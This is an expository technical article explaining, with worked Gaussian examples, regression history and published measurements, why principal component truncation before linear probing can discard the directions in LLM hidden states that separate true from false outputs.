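# Why principal component truncation can discard the directions that separate true from false model outputs

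## Hidden states, probes and principal components

Some methods for detecting false outputs from large language models train a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a passage. Each example has thousands of these numbers, and labelled examples are scarce, so many pipelines first compress the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most. If true and false outputs differ only along the discarded directions, PCA removes the difference before the classifier is trained.

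### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state at that layer and position. A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The model's architecture fixes the length of the list, regardless of the text. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) studied several models, which include the small GPT-2, with 768 numbers per hidden state, Qwen2.5-7B, with 3,584, and Pythia-6.9B, with 4,096. About 4,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate for a model with seven billion parameters.

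A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 hidden states for 100 tokens, and a detector normally uses one of them or an average. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, use the hidden state of the last input token. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses a hidden state from before the model generates its answer in one setting, and that of the second-last token of the finished text in another. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, average the hidden states of all response tokens at one middle layer. These hidden states come from a separate "observer" model that processes another model's response.

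A probe is the small classifier that turns a hidden state h into a score. The usual one is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so that p estimates the probability that the output is false. Training adjusts w and b to make p high on the false examples and low on the true ones, using logistic regression in most of these studies. It normally includes L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that reduces overfitting.

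The score depends only on the position of h along the direction w, so two hidden states that differ only at right angles to w get identical scores. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if true and false examples separate along some direction, called a truth direction. Rathmayr and colleagues chose a linear probe because it recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself. Success at detection does not show that the model uses the direction when it generates text. Roy and colleagues shifted the activations of seven models along directions derived from their probes, at six strengths each, and did not correct any wrong answers.

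### Measuring a detector

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose false answers are the positives, with three scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two true answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC has long been used in clinical diagnosis, and Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that it is equivalent to a classical rank statistic, as *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains.

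Scores on this scale depend a good deal on the choice of token. In cross-validation on 5,000 examples, Rathmayr and colleagues got 0.733 to 0.803 by averaging over the response, 0.632 to 0.703 from the second-last token and about 0.52 from the last token of the prompt. The last result is near chance, as expected, because the observer had not yet processed the response at that point.

AUROC needs no decision threshold and tolerates unequal classes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses it because its multiple-choice data had three wrong options for every right one. But AUROC can mislead in two ways, both of which appear in the results of Rathmayr and colleagues. First, their best probe had a higher AUROC than a rival detector (0.894 against 0.864) but a lower F1, a measure of accuracy at a fixed threshold (0.763 against 0.792). Second, the 0.894 is pooled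 over six text generators whose rates of unsupported responses range from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a detector can raise its AUROC just by telling weak generators from strong ones. The same probe's AUROC averages 0.857 when computed separately for each generator.

### Three meanings of "false"

Studies of these detectors attach their labels to three different things.

Some studies label whether a statement is true. The researcher supplies the text, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", and the model only processes it, so the label is the same for every model. Lee and colleagues use supplied text in pairs of factual and hallucinated examples, so that differences in how models generate text do not affect the comparison.

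Other studies label whether the model's own answer is correct. Roy and colleagues asked each model 500 trivia questions and checked its answers against the reference by exact match, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. These labels vary with the model, since the small GPT-2 was right 13.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 64.1%. They also depend on the question as much as on the answer. For Pythia-1.4B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.663 before the model had produced any answer token, so there was no false statement yet to detect. The probe must have been picking up something closer to how likely the model was to get the question wrong.

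A third label, hallucination against a source text, marks whether a document supports the summary or answer that a model wrote from it. Rathmayr and colleagues train on 15,090 such responses from RAGTruth, where human annotators marked the unsupported passages. A response counts as positive if it contains at least one unsupported passage. Under this label, a true sentence counts as a hallucination if its content is missing from the source, while an error copied from the source does not.

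The categories overlap in practice. One of the three datasets that Lee and colleagues use is HaluEval, which *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes as a test of support by the input context. The given texts in that dataset are therefore labelled by whether the source supports them. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the single label "hallucination" across 17 datasets, from trivia and summaries to code and tool use, and has another language model assign it. Using one label makes detectors easier to compare, but it doesn't show which kind of falsehood a detector has found.

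The labels are not interchangeable, so a finding about PCA under one label may well fail under another. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on at least 100,000 question-answering examples, without source text, labelled by overlap with the reference answer. When tested on RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.642 to 0.723, against 0.879 to 0.894 for probes trained on far fewer examples from RAGTruth itself. Differences in layer, numerical precision and compression confound the comparison, but a gap of 0.080 to 0.208 remained when neither set of probes used compression.

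### Principal component analysis, step by step

Suppose that a researcher has n hidden states h₁, …, hₙ, each with d entries. PCA then runs as follows.

1. Centre the data: compute the average hidden state h̄ and subtract it from every example.
2. Form the covariance matrix S = (1/(n−1)) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ. It has d rows and d columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells hold the covariances between pairs of entries.
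3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the directions v that S stretches without turning: Sv = λv. The number λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along v. Order the eigenvectors from the largest λ to the smallest. These are the principal components (PCs).
4. Keep the first k components and replace each hidden state by its k coordinates along them. Dropping the rest is truncation.

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the eigenvectors by maximising variance. The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀSv, where S is the covariance matrix, and a v that maximises it must satisfy Sv = λv. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

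The documentation for *PCA* in the Python library scikit-learn uses an example with six points in a plane: (−1, −1), (−2, −1), (−3, −2), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2). They average to zero, so centring changes nothing. The variances are 5.6 and 2.4, and the covariance is 3.6. The eigenvalues are about 7.94 and 0.06, so the first component, which points roughly along (0.84, 0.54), explains 99.2% of the variance and the second explains 0.8%. Truncation to k = 1 replaces the six points with their projections onto the line along the first component.

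That line minimises the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of squared distances between the original points and their projections. More generally, the first k components span the k-dimensional subspace that minimises this error. The error equals n − 1 times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so minimising it is the same as maximising the variance kept. For the six points, the error is about 0.3 out of a total of 40.

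Labels enter nowhere in this procedure. The scikit-learn routine does accept a label argument, for compatibility with other routines, and its documentation describes that argument in one word: "Ignored". Suppose that the three points on the left are false statements and the three on the right are true. The first component then separates the classes perfectly. Now change the labels, so that (−3, −2), (−1, −1) and (2, 1) are false and the other three are true. PCA returns the same components with the same shares, but this time the second component separates the classes perfectly, with its 0.8% of the variance, while the first ranks at best six of the nine pairs correctly. (Partial least squares, a relative of PCA, does use the labels to choose its directions.)

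Each component's share of the variance also depends on the units. Dividing each entry of the hidden state by its standard deviation first, as Rathmayr and colleagues do, changes the components. Jolliffe and Cadima note that more components are then often needed to reach the same percentage of variance. The scikit-learn routine centres the data but does not rescale them, so two studies that both report "95% of variance" may have kept quite different subspaces if only one rescaled the data.

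### Why researchers truncate before probing

The main reason to apply PCA before training a probe is that labelled examples are scarce. With 400 training examples and 4,000 dimensions, a linear probe without a penalty can nearly always fit any labelling, even a random one. Rathmayr and colleagues trained a probe on 15,090 examples with 5,120 dimensions and the default penalty, and it still overfitted, with an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training data and 0.801 on the test data. Projecting to 512 components reduced the number of parameters from 5,121 to 513 and raised the test AUROC to 0.894. A tuned L2 penalty on all 5,120 dimensions controlled the overfitting just as well, so the advantage of PCA here is that it needs no tuning.

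Statisticians had a related reason to use principal components long before language models. They began using them in linear regression to remedy collinearity (Cook, 2007), which occurs when predictors are so strongly correlated that estimates of their separate weights become unstable.

Speed is only a limited reason to use PCA. Fitting a probe on 512 numbers takes less compute than fitting one on 5,120, but PCA doesn't make scoring faster. Centring, projection and the probe are all linear up to the final σ, so they combine into a single weight vector of full length, and scoring a new example takes one dot product with or without PCA.

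Researchers also use PCA to plot hidden states in two dimensions, and true and false outputs sometimes separate in these plots. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports clear separation along the leading components for two models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wong and colleagues began with similar plots but moved to probes because directions of maximal variance "need not align with task-relevant variables". Their probes could still identify the correct option in the last layers, where it may no longer be a dominant axis of variation. Overlap between true and false outputs in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information to separate them.

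### How many components to keep

One common way to choose how many components to keep is to fix the number, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with 512. Another is to add components until together they explain a target share of the variance, such as 95%. The scikit-learn routine supports both by accepting either a whole number or a fraction in the same argument. Roy and colleagues used the 95% rule and kept 97 to 184 components, depending on the model and the data split. Their sample size also limits the number of components, because 400 training examples vary along at most 399 directions, however long the hidden state.

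The 95% cut-off is one convention among several. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% a common, if subjective, cut-off. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* gives 70% to 95% as the usual range, and cites the statistician J. E. Jackson as strongly opposed to such cut-offs, except perhaps for exploring unfamiliar data. A researcher can instead choose k by detection performance, as Rathmayr and colleagues did when they chose 512. The number of components kept then depends on the labels, but the components are still ranked by variance alone.

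All these rules treat a component's share of variance as a guide to its value. This is true by construction for reconstructing the data, but for detecting false outputs it is an assumption that has to be tested. *Principal Component Analysis*, a set of university course notes, states only that the directions in which predictors vary most are "often" also the ones that matter for the response.

Lee and colleagues computed the mean shift, the difference between the average hidden states of factual and hallucinated examples, for three models on three datasets. The direction of that shift accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, yet the two averages lie 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along it. This gives reason to doubt that truncation would keep the shift, but it does not prove that truncation would lose it. The 3% figure is an upper bound, and the average direction in a 4,000-dimensional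 space carries only 0.025% of the variance, so the shift could still lie largely within the leading components. Whether truncation keeps it depends on its angle to those components and on how widely the examples of each class scatter around their own average, and neither can be determined from the percentage alone.

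## Two Gaussian classes that differ along a low-variance direction

Two Gaussian classes with the same within-class covariance are the simplest case in which we can track both the angle of the mean shift and the scatter around each class mean exactly through a truncation. Real hidden states are only roughly Gaussian, and true and false outputs may have different covariances. The simple case still gives a formula for how much each component helps a detector, which depends on more than the component's variance.

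### What a set of components is worth

Let π be the share of false examples (a proportion here, not the constant 3.14), so that 1−π is the share of true ones. Within each class, the hidden states scatter around the class average with covariance Σ_W, and the two averages differ by the mean shift δ. The overall average lies on the line between them, (1−π)δ away from the false average and πδ away from the true one. Weighting the squares of these offsets by the class shares gives

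π(1−π)²δδᵀ + (1−π)π²δδᵀ = π(1−π)δδᵀ.

This is the covariance that comes from having two classes at all. Adding the scatter within them gives the total covariance:

Σ = Σ_W + π(1−π)δδᵀ.

PCA finds the eigenvectors of Σ, and nothing in that calculation separates the class term from the rest.

Now keep some set S of the components, with eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues λ_j. Along v_j the two averages are v_j·δ apart and the total variance is λ_j. Define

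Q_S = Σ (v_j·δ)²/λ_j, summed over the components in S.

This measures the shift against the total variance, but a detector has to contend only with the scatter inside each class. For a single component, the within-class variance is λ − π(1−π)(v·δ)², so the squared distance between the averages in within-class units is (v·δ)² divided by that. Dividing top and bottom by λ gives Q/(1 − π(1−π)Q). The same expression holds for any number of components, by the Sherman–Morrison formula for inverting a matrix after subtracting an outer product:

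Δ_S² = Q_S / (1 − π(1−π)Q_S).

Δ_S is the Mahalanobis distance between the classes in the coordinates that truncation keeps. It fixes the best AUROC that any linear probe can reach. Take a score w·h whose standard deviation within each class is s. The difference between the scores of a random false example and a random true one is Gaussian, with mean w·δ and standard deviation s√2, so the false example scores higher with probability Φ(w·δ/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The best choice of w makes w·δ/s equal to Δ_S, so

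best AUROC = Φ(Δ_S/√2).

A distance of 1 gives 0.76, a distance of 2 gives 0.92, and a distance of 3 gives 0.98.

Q_S is a sum with one term per component, and Δ_S increases with Q_S. Component j contributes (v_j·δ)²/λ_j, so for a given shift along a component, a smaller variance makes it more useful for detection. The best k components for detection are those with the largest values of this ratio, but PCA ranks components by λ_j alone. Truncation lowers Δ_S unless δ is orthogonal to every dropped component.

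In *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*, Chang (1983) derived a relation between the distance separating two Gaussian populations and any subset of the principal components. Analysts habitually kept the components with the largest eigenvalues before clustering, but Chang proved that these do not necessarily contain more of the distance. In his example, which used generated data, the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues held the information that separated the populations, so dropping even the lowest-variance component would lose some of it.

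### Two worked examples

Suppose hidden states have three entries, with Σ_W = diag(100, 25, 1), δ = (0, 0, 2) and π = ½. The class term adds ¼ × 2² = 1 to the variance of the third entry, so the total covariance is diag(100, 25, 2) and the principal components are the three coordinate axes in order. The first explains 78.7% of the variance and the first two explain 98.4%, so the 95% rule keeps the first two.

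With all three components, Q is 4/2 = 2 and Δ² is 2/(1 − ¼ × 2) = 4, so the distance is 2 and the best AUROC is 0.92. Dropping the third component, which holds only 1.6% of the variance, reduces Q to zero and the AUROC to 0.50, which is chance level.

The 95% rule drops the third component until the shift δ reaches a length of about 4.7. Just below that length, a probe on the full data would have an AUROC above 0.999, while a probe on the truncated data would still do no better than chance.

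If Σ_W is instead the identity matrix, with everything else unchanged, the total covariance becomes diag(1, 1, 2). The first component is then the direction of δ, so truncating to one component keeps the full distance of 2 and the AUROC of 0.92, even though it discards half of the variance. Whenever the within-class scatter is the same in every direction, only the difference between the class means adds variance along one direction, so PCA ranks that direction first. The two examples have the same δ, class shares and achievable AUROC, and differ only in the variation that the label does not explain.

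Truncation can keep most of δ and still weaken the detector. With Σ_W = diag(100, 25, 1) as before and δ = (10, 0, 2), the first two components keep 97.6% of the squared length of δ, but the best AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.76. The gap of 10 along the first axis is only one within-class standard deviation, while the gap of 2 along the third axis is two. A researcher who checks whether truncation keeps the mean shift therefore has to measure the shift relative to the within-class spread, because truncation can remove most of the separation and leave the raw length almost intact.

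*Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) compares methods that look for the separating direction without labels, using simulated samples from a mixture of two Gaussian groups in three dimensions. In a sample of 100, PCA found a direction with no information about the groups, while the other methods differed little from one another. Variance is a poor criterion when the groups differ along a low-variance direction, and methods that use other properties of unlabelled data can do better, so PCA's lack of labels doesn't fully explain its failure.

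Rescaling can move a problem from the first example towards the second. Dividing each entry by its overall standard deviation turns diag(100, 25, 2) into the identity. All three axes then have equal variance, so PCA has no basis for ranking the third axis either last or first. To guarantee that δ is the first component, a researcher would have to rescale by the within-class covariance, which requires labels.

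Win-Vector Blog's *Principal Components Regression, Pt.1* shows how much scaling can matter, using simulated data in which five of 50 variables carry the signal and the other 45 have larger scales. Without rescaling, the significant predictors were mostly the last six of the 50 components. After each variable was rescaled to unit standard deviation, the first 20 components explained 50% of the variance of the response in new data, against 48% for a regression on all 50 variables. The poor scaling was deliberate, and it is easy to correct when variables come in arbitrary units. But the large within-class variances of a hidden state may reflect topic, length or style, spread across many entries, and rescaling each entry separately does not remove them.

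### Rare classes and small samples

The factor π(1−π) is 0.25 when the classes are equally common and 0.0099 when one of them makes up 1% of the data, which makes the class term in the total covariance about 25 times smaller. PCA is therefore less likely to keep the direction that separates true from false outputs when false outputs are rare. The two classes are still just as easy to tell apart along that direction, because δ, Σ_W and the distance between the classes have not changed.

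In the example with identity covariance, the variance along δ drops from 2 to 1.04 when false outputs fall from half of the data to 1%. If one of the other two within-class variances is 1.1 instead of 1, truncation to one component keeps δ when the classes are balanced but discards it when false outputs are 1%, and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.50. In the example with Σ_W = diag(100, 25, 1), a shift along the third axis must be longer than 9.8 to rank among the top two components when the classes are balanced, and longer than 49 when false outputs are 1%. A researcher with labels can avoid the effect of imbalance by fitting PCA to equal numbers of each class, but this is not possible for someone searching unlabelled outputs for a rare behaviour, such as one that a rare trigger sets off.

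All of these calculations use the exact covariance matrix. In practice, researchers estimate it from n examples, and when d is comparable to n or larger the estimate contains a great deal of noise. Take the favourable case again, with Σ_W = σ²I and one direction, δ, that has additional variance. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model. A result in random matrix theory that goes back to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché gives a threshold for large d and n. The leading component of the sample carries information about δ only if

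π(1−π)|δ|² > σ²√(d/n), approximately.

Below the threshold, the leading component of the sample is nearly at right angles to δ, even though δ is the leading component of the true covariance.

For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, √(d/n) is about 2.02. With balanced classes, δ must then be longer than about 2.8σ, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, before the first component begins to align with it. The first component can therefore show no separation between two classes that the best possible linear probe would separate almost completely. For the shift of length 2 from the worked example, this alignment would begin only with more than 4,096 balanced examples, or about 2.6 million if 1% of outputs were false.

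Labels help a great deal here. At the balanced threshold, a probe whose weights are the mean of 500 false examples minus the mean of 500 true ones would have an expected AUROC of about 0.88, while the first principal component of the same 1,000 examples would have one close to 0.50. Keeping more components recovers part of δ, because below the threshold δ is spread across many components, with only a small part in each.

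The threshold is only a rough guide for hidden states because their variance is far from even. In Roy and colleagues' data, fewer than half of the possible components held 95% of the variance. When the noise is uneven, PCA can also rank directions of large within-class variance above δ, as in the first worked example. This problem arises even with the exact covariance, and a small sample generally adds to it.

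### Low-variance components that predict

Most of the older evidence on how often useful signals lie in low-variance components comes from linear regression, where a numerical response takes the place of the true/false label. The two problems match closely because, if the label is coded as 0 or 1, its squared correlation with component j is π(1−π)(v_j·δ)²/λ_j, which is a constant times the component's worth to a detector.

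In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) tried to correct what he saw as a spreading misconception that components should be dropped based on variance alone. The original proposals had kept or dropped components according to their association with the response, as with any other predictor. By the 1970s, textbooks and articles were recommending the variance rule, and one of them credited it to earlier writers who had not proposed it. One of those writers, J. N. R. Jeffers, had advised analysts to examine every component because even one with a small variance might be related to the response.

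Three of Jolliffe's four examples came from published work:

- In a chemical engineering problem with nine predictors, six components mattered. One was the eighth, with 0.06% of the variance.
- In a study that predicted the onset date of the monsoon from ten weather variables, the most important components were the eighth, the second and the tenth, in that order. The tenth had less than 1% of the variance.
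- In an economic data set with six variables, the fourth and fifth components belonged in the regression, with 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance.

Jolliffe's fourth example is the most instructive because it has a physical explanation. Airports need to predict the height of the cloud base, which depends on humidity near the ground. The difference between the surface temperature and the dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) measures that humidity. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference very little. If they had equal variances and a correlation of 0.98, the difference would account for 1% of their total variance. Jolliffe tested the idea on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, with sea-surface temperature as a third variable. The last component, which was approximately the difference between the two temperatures,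 had 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

In the cloud-base example, two quantities share a large common source of variation, and the response depends on the small difference between them. Hidden states could plausibly have the same structure. If a model represented both what a statement asserts and what the model has learnt about the subject, and the two mostly varied together with the topic, then truth might be a small difference between them. Whether models do represent truth this way is an empirical question.

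In 1998, Hadi and Ling showed that the first p−1 of p principal components can contribute nothing to a regression while the last one contributes everything. This happens when the vector of true regression coefficients points along the last eigenvector. The response is then a multiple of the last component plus noise, and the other components are uncorrelated with the response. The first worked example above is the same situation with a true/false label in place of the response. The theorem does not show that such cases are common.

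Jolliffe's *Principal Components in Regression Analysis*, a later textbook chapter, gives two larger examples with more mixed results. The first predicts the compressive strength of 180 pit props, the timbers that support mine tunnels, from 13 other measurements. The twelfth component has 0.3% of the variance but ranks fifth by the size of its t-statistic. The second example predicts average income in 168 local government areas from 28 demographic variables. The 22nd component is the sixth most predictive, but seven of the ten most predictive components are also among the ten with the largest variance, and the first component is the best predictor. Ranking by variance took 20 components to explain 85.1% of the variance in income, while the ten components most correlated with income explained 84.8%.

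### Mosteller and Tukey's defence

Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey defended truncation in a 1977 textbook passage that Cook (2007) quotes in *Fisher Lecture*. They asked how an analyst could choose combinations of predictors before knowing the response, since a malicious person who knew the predictors could always invent a response that made the choice look terrible. But they did not expect this of nature, which they called, after Einstein, "tricky, but not downright mean". The statistician David Cox had taken the opposite view in 1968, seeing no logical reason why the response should not be closely tied to the least important component.

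Jolliffe replied that examples in which low-variance components matter are easy to find and may be rather common. His examples refute any claim that such components never matter. But he selected them to make that point, so they don't show how often truncation by variance would fail on a data set not chosen for that purpose.

In *Comment*, Li (2007) drew a random covariance matrix for two predictors, drew the regression coefficients independently of it, and checked which principal component had the higher correlation with the response. The first component did with probability 0.65, or 0.735 when he drew the matrix another way. So the leading component has an advantage even when the coefficients don't depend on the predictors' covariance. Li called this tendency modest and thought that dimension reduction that used the response should still do substantially better.

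Later work made this precise. Jones, Artemiou and Li (2020), in *On the predictive potential of kernel principal components*, review a formula that Ni derived in 2011. For a randomly oriented coefficient vector, the probability that component i is more strongly correlated with the response than a lower-ranking component j is the average of

arctan(√(λ_i/λ_j)) / 90°.

If two components have equal variances, each has a probability of 0.5 of having the stronger correlation with the response. If one has four times the variance of the other, its probability rises to 0.70. In Li's first simulation, the exact value is about 0.64. Jones and colleagues also looked at 140 real data sets from three collections, using kernel principal components, which extend PCA to non-linear functions of the predictors. Higher-ranking components tended to have stronger correlations with the response, and the first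 component's correlations were considerably stronger than the others'. Jones and colleagues stress that this tendency is probabilistic. The defence therefore describes ordinary data fairly well.

This theory applies differently to mean shifts, because its conclusion depends on which vector is assumed to have a random direction. *Rejoinder* (Cook, 2007) gives the squared correlation of the first component with the response, and the same form applies to every component. For component j, with direction v_j and variance λ_j, it is proportional to λ_j(β·v_j)², where β is the vector of regression coefficients. If β has no preferred direction, leading components tend to correlate more strongly with the response than later ones, because the variance is a multiplier. For two classes whose means differ by δ, the same squared correlation is proportional to (δ·v_j)²/λ_j. If δ has no preferred direction,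 leading components tend to correlate less strongly with the class label than later ones, because the variance is now a divisor.

The reversal is exact in the limit of a small shift, where δ hardly affects the components. In that limit, a component with four times the variance of another is the more predictive of the two with probability 0.30, compared with 0.70 for a random β. With 100 times the variance, the probability is 0.06, compared with 0.94. Both assumptions are "neutral", but they lead to opposite conclusions about truncation.

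The same reversal applies to a guarantee that Jones and colleagues cite from Hall and Yang. In linear regression, taking components in order of variance minimises the worst possible error at each step. For a β of fixed length, this follows because dropping component j adds at most λ_j|β|² to the error. For a small δ of fixed length, however, dropping component j can reduce Δ² by up to about |δ|²/λ_j, which is greatest for the components with the least variance.

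Neither assumption is obviously right for a trained language model, because the same training produces both its mean shifts and its within-class variation. A network that uses truth heavily might give it a large share of the variance, which would support the defence. But one can also argue that truth is only one of thousands of distinctions a hidden state must carry, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a large share. The theory does not determine which view is closer to the facts, so we need measurements on actual hidden states in place of Mosteller and Tukey's confidence in nature.

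### When truncation helps even though it loses information

The comparison so far has been between the best possible probes before and after truncation. Training on a limited number of labels doesn't produce the best possible probe, and a probe trained after truncation can score better on new data than one trained without it, even if truncation discards useful information.

A standard large-sample approximation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a linear discriminant with no penalty uses k coordinates and n training examples, half from each class. Its AUROC on new data is about Φ(D/√2), with

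D = Δ²√(1 − k/n) / √(Δ² + 4k/n).

The term 4k/n comes from error in the estimated mean shift, and √(1 − k/n) comes from error in the estimated within-class covariance. D is close to Δ when k is small compared with n, and falls to zero as k approaches n.

With 1,000 examples in 900 dimensions and a true distance Δ of 3, the best possible AUROC is 0.98, but the trained discriminant reaches only 0.71. If truncation to 100 components discards a third of Δ², the best possible AUROC falls to 0.96, but the trained discriminant's AUROC rises to 0.94. In this example, truncation improves the trained discriminant as long as the 100 components retain more than one ninth of Δ². If they retain none of it, as in the first worked example, the AUROC is 0.50 at any sample size.

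This trade of bias for variance is the best argument for truncation, and it assumes only that the leading components hold a fair part of the signal. Cook conjectures that when an analyst fits a model with fewer dimensions than the truth requires, the lower variance will often outweigh the added bias. He was writing about his own methods, which use the response to choose the dimensions, so his conjecture supports dimension reduction in general more than PCA.

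One advantage of choosing dimensions without the response is that it avoids selecting them for chance correlations, which become more numerous as the number of candidates grows. Cook points out that Mosteller and Tukey agreed with R. A. Fisher, who in 1924 had more weather variables than harvests and insisted on choosing among them without reference to the crop record. In the income example, the ten components had an advantage over the leading 20 because the analysis chose them using the same data on which it measured the fit. PCA ignores the labels, so it cannot overfit to them, but the probe trained afterwards still can.

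A well-chosen L2 penalty also controls the variance, but it shrinks a probe's reliance on low-variance directions gradually, whereas truncation removes them entirely. The example of 900 dimensions favors truncation because the comparison is with an unpenalized discriminant. Truncation also does not always reduce the variance. *A note on the variance in principal component regression* (van der Veen, 2023) shows that when a dropped component matters for the response, its contribution adds to the residual variance, which can make the estimated coefficients more variable than those of an ordinary regression on all the predictors. If the dropped component is irrelevant, the coefficients become less variable. An analyst cannot tell from the eigenvalues which will happen, so van der Veen recommends choosing components by cross-validation or significance tests, or using ridge regression or partial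 least squares instead.

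## True and false statements, and how much of the variance truth takes up

Early plots of hidden states seemed to support Mosteller and Tukey. For *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark assembled sets of short, unambiguous statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and plotted a model's hidden states along the leading principal components. True and false statements formed visibly separate groups, even though PCA does not use the labels. Later studies reuse these statement sets, so it matters how much the result depends on how Marks and Tegmark built them.

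### Why curated statements put truth among the leading components

The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus π(1−π)δδᵀ, where π is the fraction of statements that are true and δ is the difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements. Curated datasets make the first term small and the second large. All the statements about cities follow one template in which only the city and country names change, so differences in topic, length and sentence structure add almost nothing to the within-class covariance. Researchers also usually read the hidden state at the final full stop, so the current token is the same for every statement. Equal numbers of true and false statements give π(1−π) its largest possible value, 0.25.

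Suppose δ, the difference between the true and false averages, has length 4, the within-class variance along δ is 1, and the largest variance in the directions uncorrelated with δ is 3. With balanced labels, the total variance along δ is 1 + 4 = 5, so δ is the first principal component. If the researcher pools several topics, and the differences between topics raise the largest other variance from 3 to 13, δ is no longer the first component. In both cases, the averages are four within-class standard deviations apart, and the best possible AUROC is 0.998.

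A PCA plot of one uniformly worded, balanced set is therefore close to the most favourable test that truncation could get.

### Measured shares on nine tasks

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the variance lies along a truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. They trained a logistic probe on each of nine sets of statements with balanced labels, and took the probe's weight vector as the truth direction. They then found the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it. At layer 25, the shares of the total variance were as follows.

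| Task | Example | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| F1: one negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.62% | 8.51% |
| F2: two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.30% | 18.46% |
| F3: counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: … | 3.28% | 11.63% |
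| F4: counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: … | 1.12% | 42.63% |
| F5: two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | 1.06% | 34.75% |
| A1: one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.01% | 32.56% |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.49% | 28.17% |

The first three tasks use Marks and Tegmark's statements, and their results support the favourable picture. On F1 and F2, the truth direction has more variance than any direction perpendicular to it. The first principal component must therefore lie within 45° of the truth direction, and scores along it must have a correlation of at least 0.71 with the probe's scores. Truncation to this one component would keep much of what the probe uses.

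On the arithmetic tasks, the truth direction accounts for about 1% of the variance or less, while one other direction accounts for around 30%. The operator and the size of the numbers are obvious candidates for what varies along it. The arithmetic statements have wording as uniform and labels as balanced as the statements about cities, so these two properties are not enough to give truth a large share of the variance.

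However, even 1% of the variance is a lot for one direction out of 4,096. A direction that lies entirely among the dropped components cannot have more variance than the largest of them, which has at most 1/(k+1) of the total after truncation to k components. Truncation to 99 or more components therefore cannot remove the whole truth direction for A1, and the threshold for A2 is about 150. It could still remove part of the direction, which might be the most useful part. Truncation to ten components could remove all of it.

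These shares are measured along a probe's weight vector, which is not the mean shift δ. In the Gaussian model, the best probe's weights are proportional to Σ_W⁻¹δ, which gives extra weight to directions with little within-class variance. The variance along this vector never exceeds the variance along δ, so for an ideal probe the measured share would be a lower bound on the mean shift's share. A probe trained on 700 examples, as for the arithmetic tasks, only approximates the ideal one.

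Second, the variance along a truth direction includes the scatter within each class. On F4, the probe's AUROC is 0.82, which under the Gaussian model means the class averages are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. The difference between true and false then accounts for roughly 30% of the variance along the direction, or 0.3% of the total variance.

### Sixty per cent and ten per cent

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report a much larger figure in *Truth is Universal*, where the first component explains about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements. But this is a share of the variance that remained after they prepared the data in two steps. They took hidden states from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct for statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the home countries of inventors. They first subtracted each topic's average, which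 removes the differences between topics. Within each topic, they then averaged the true statements into one vector and the false statements into another, a step that uses the true/false labels.

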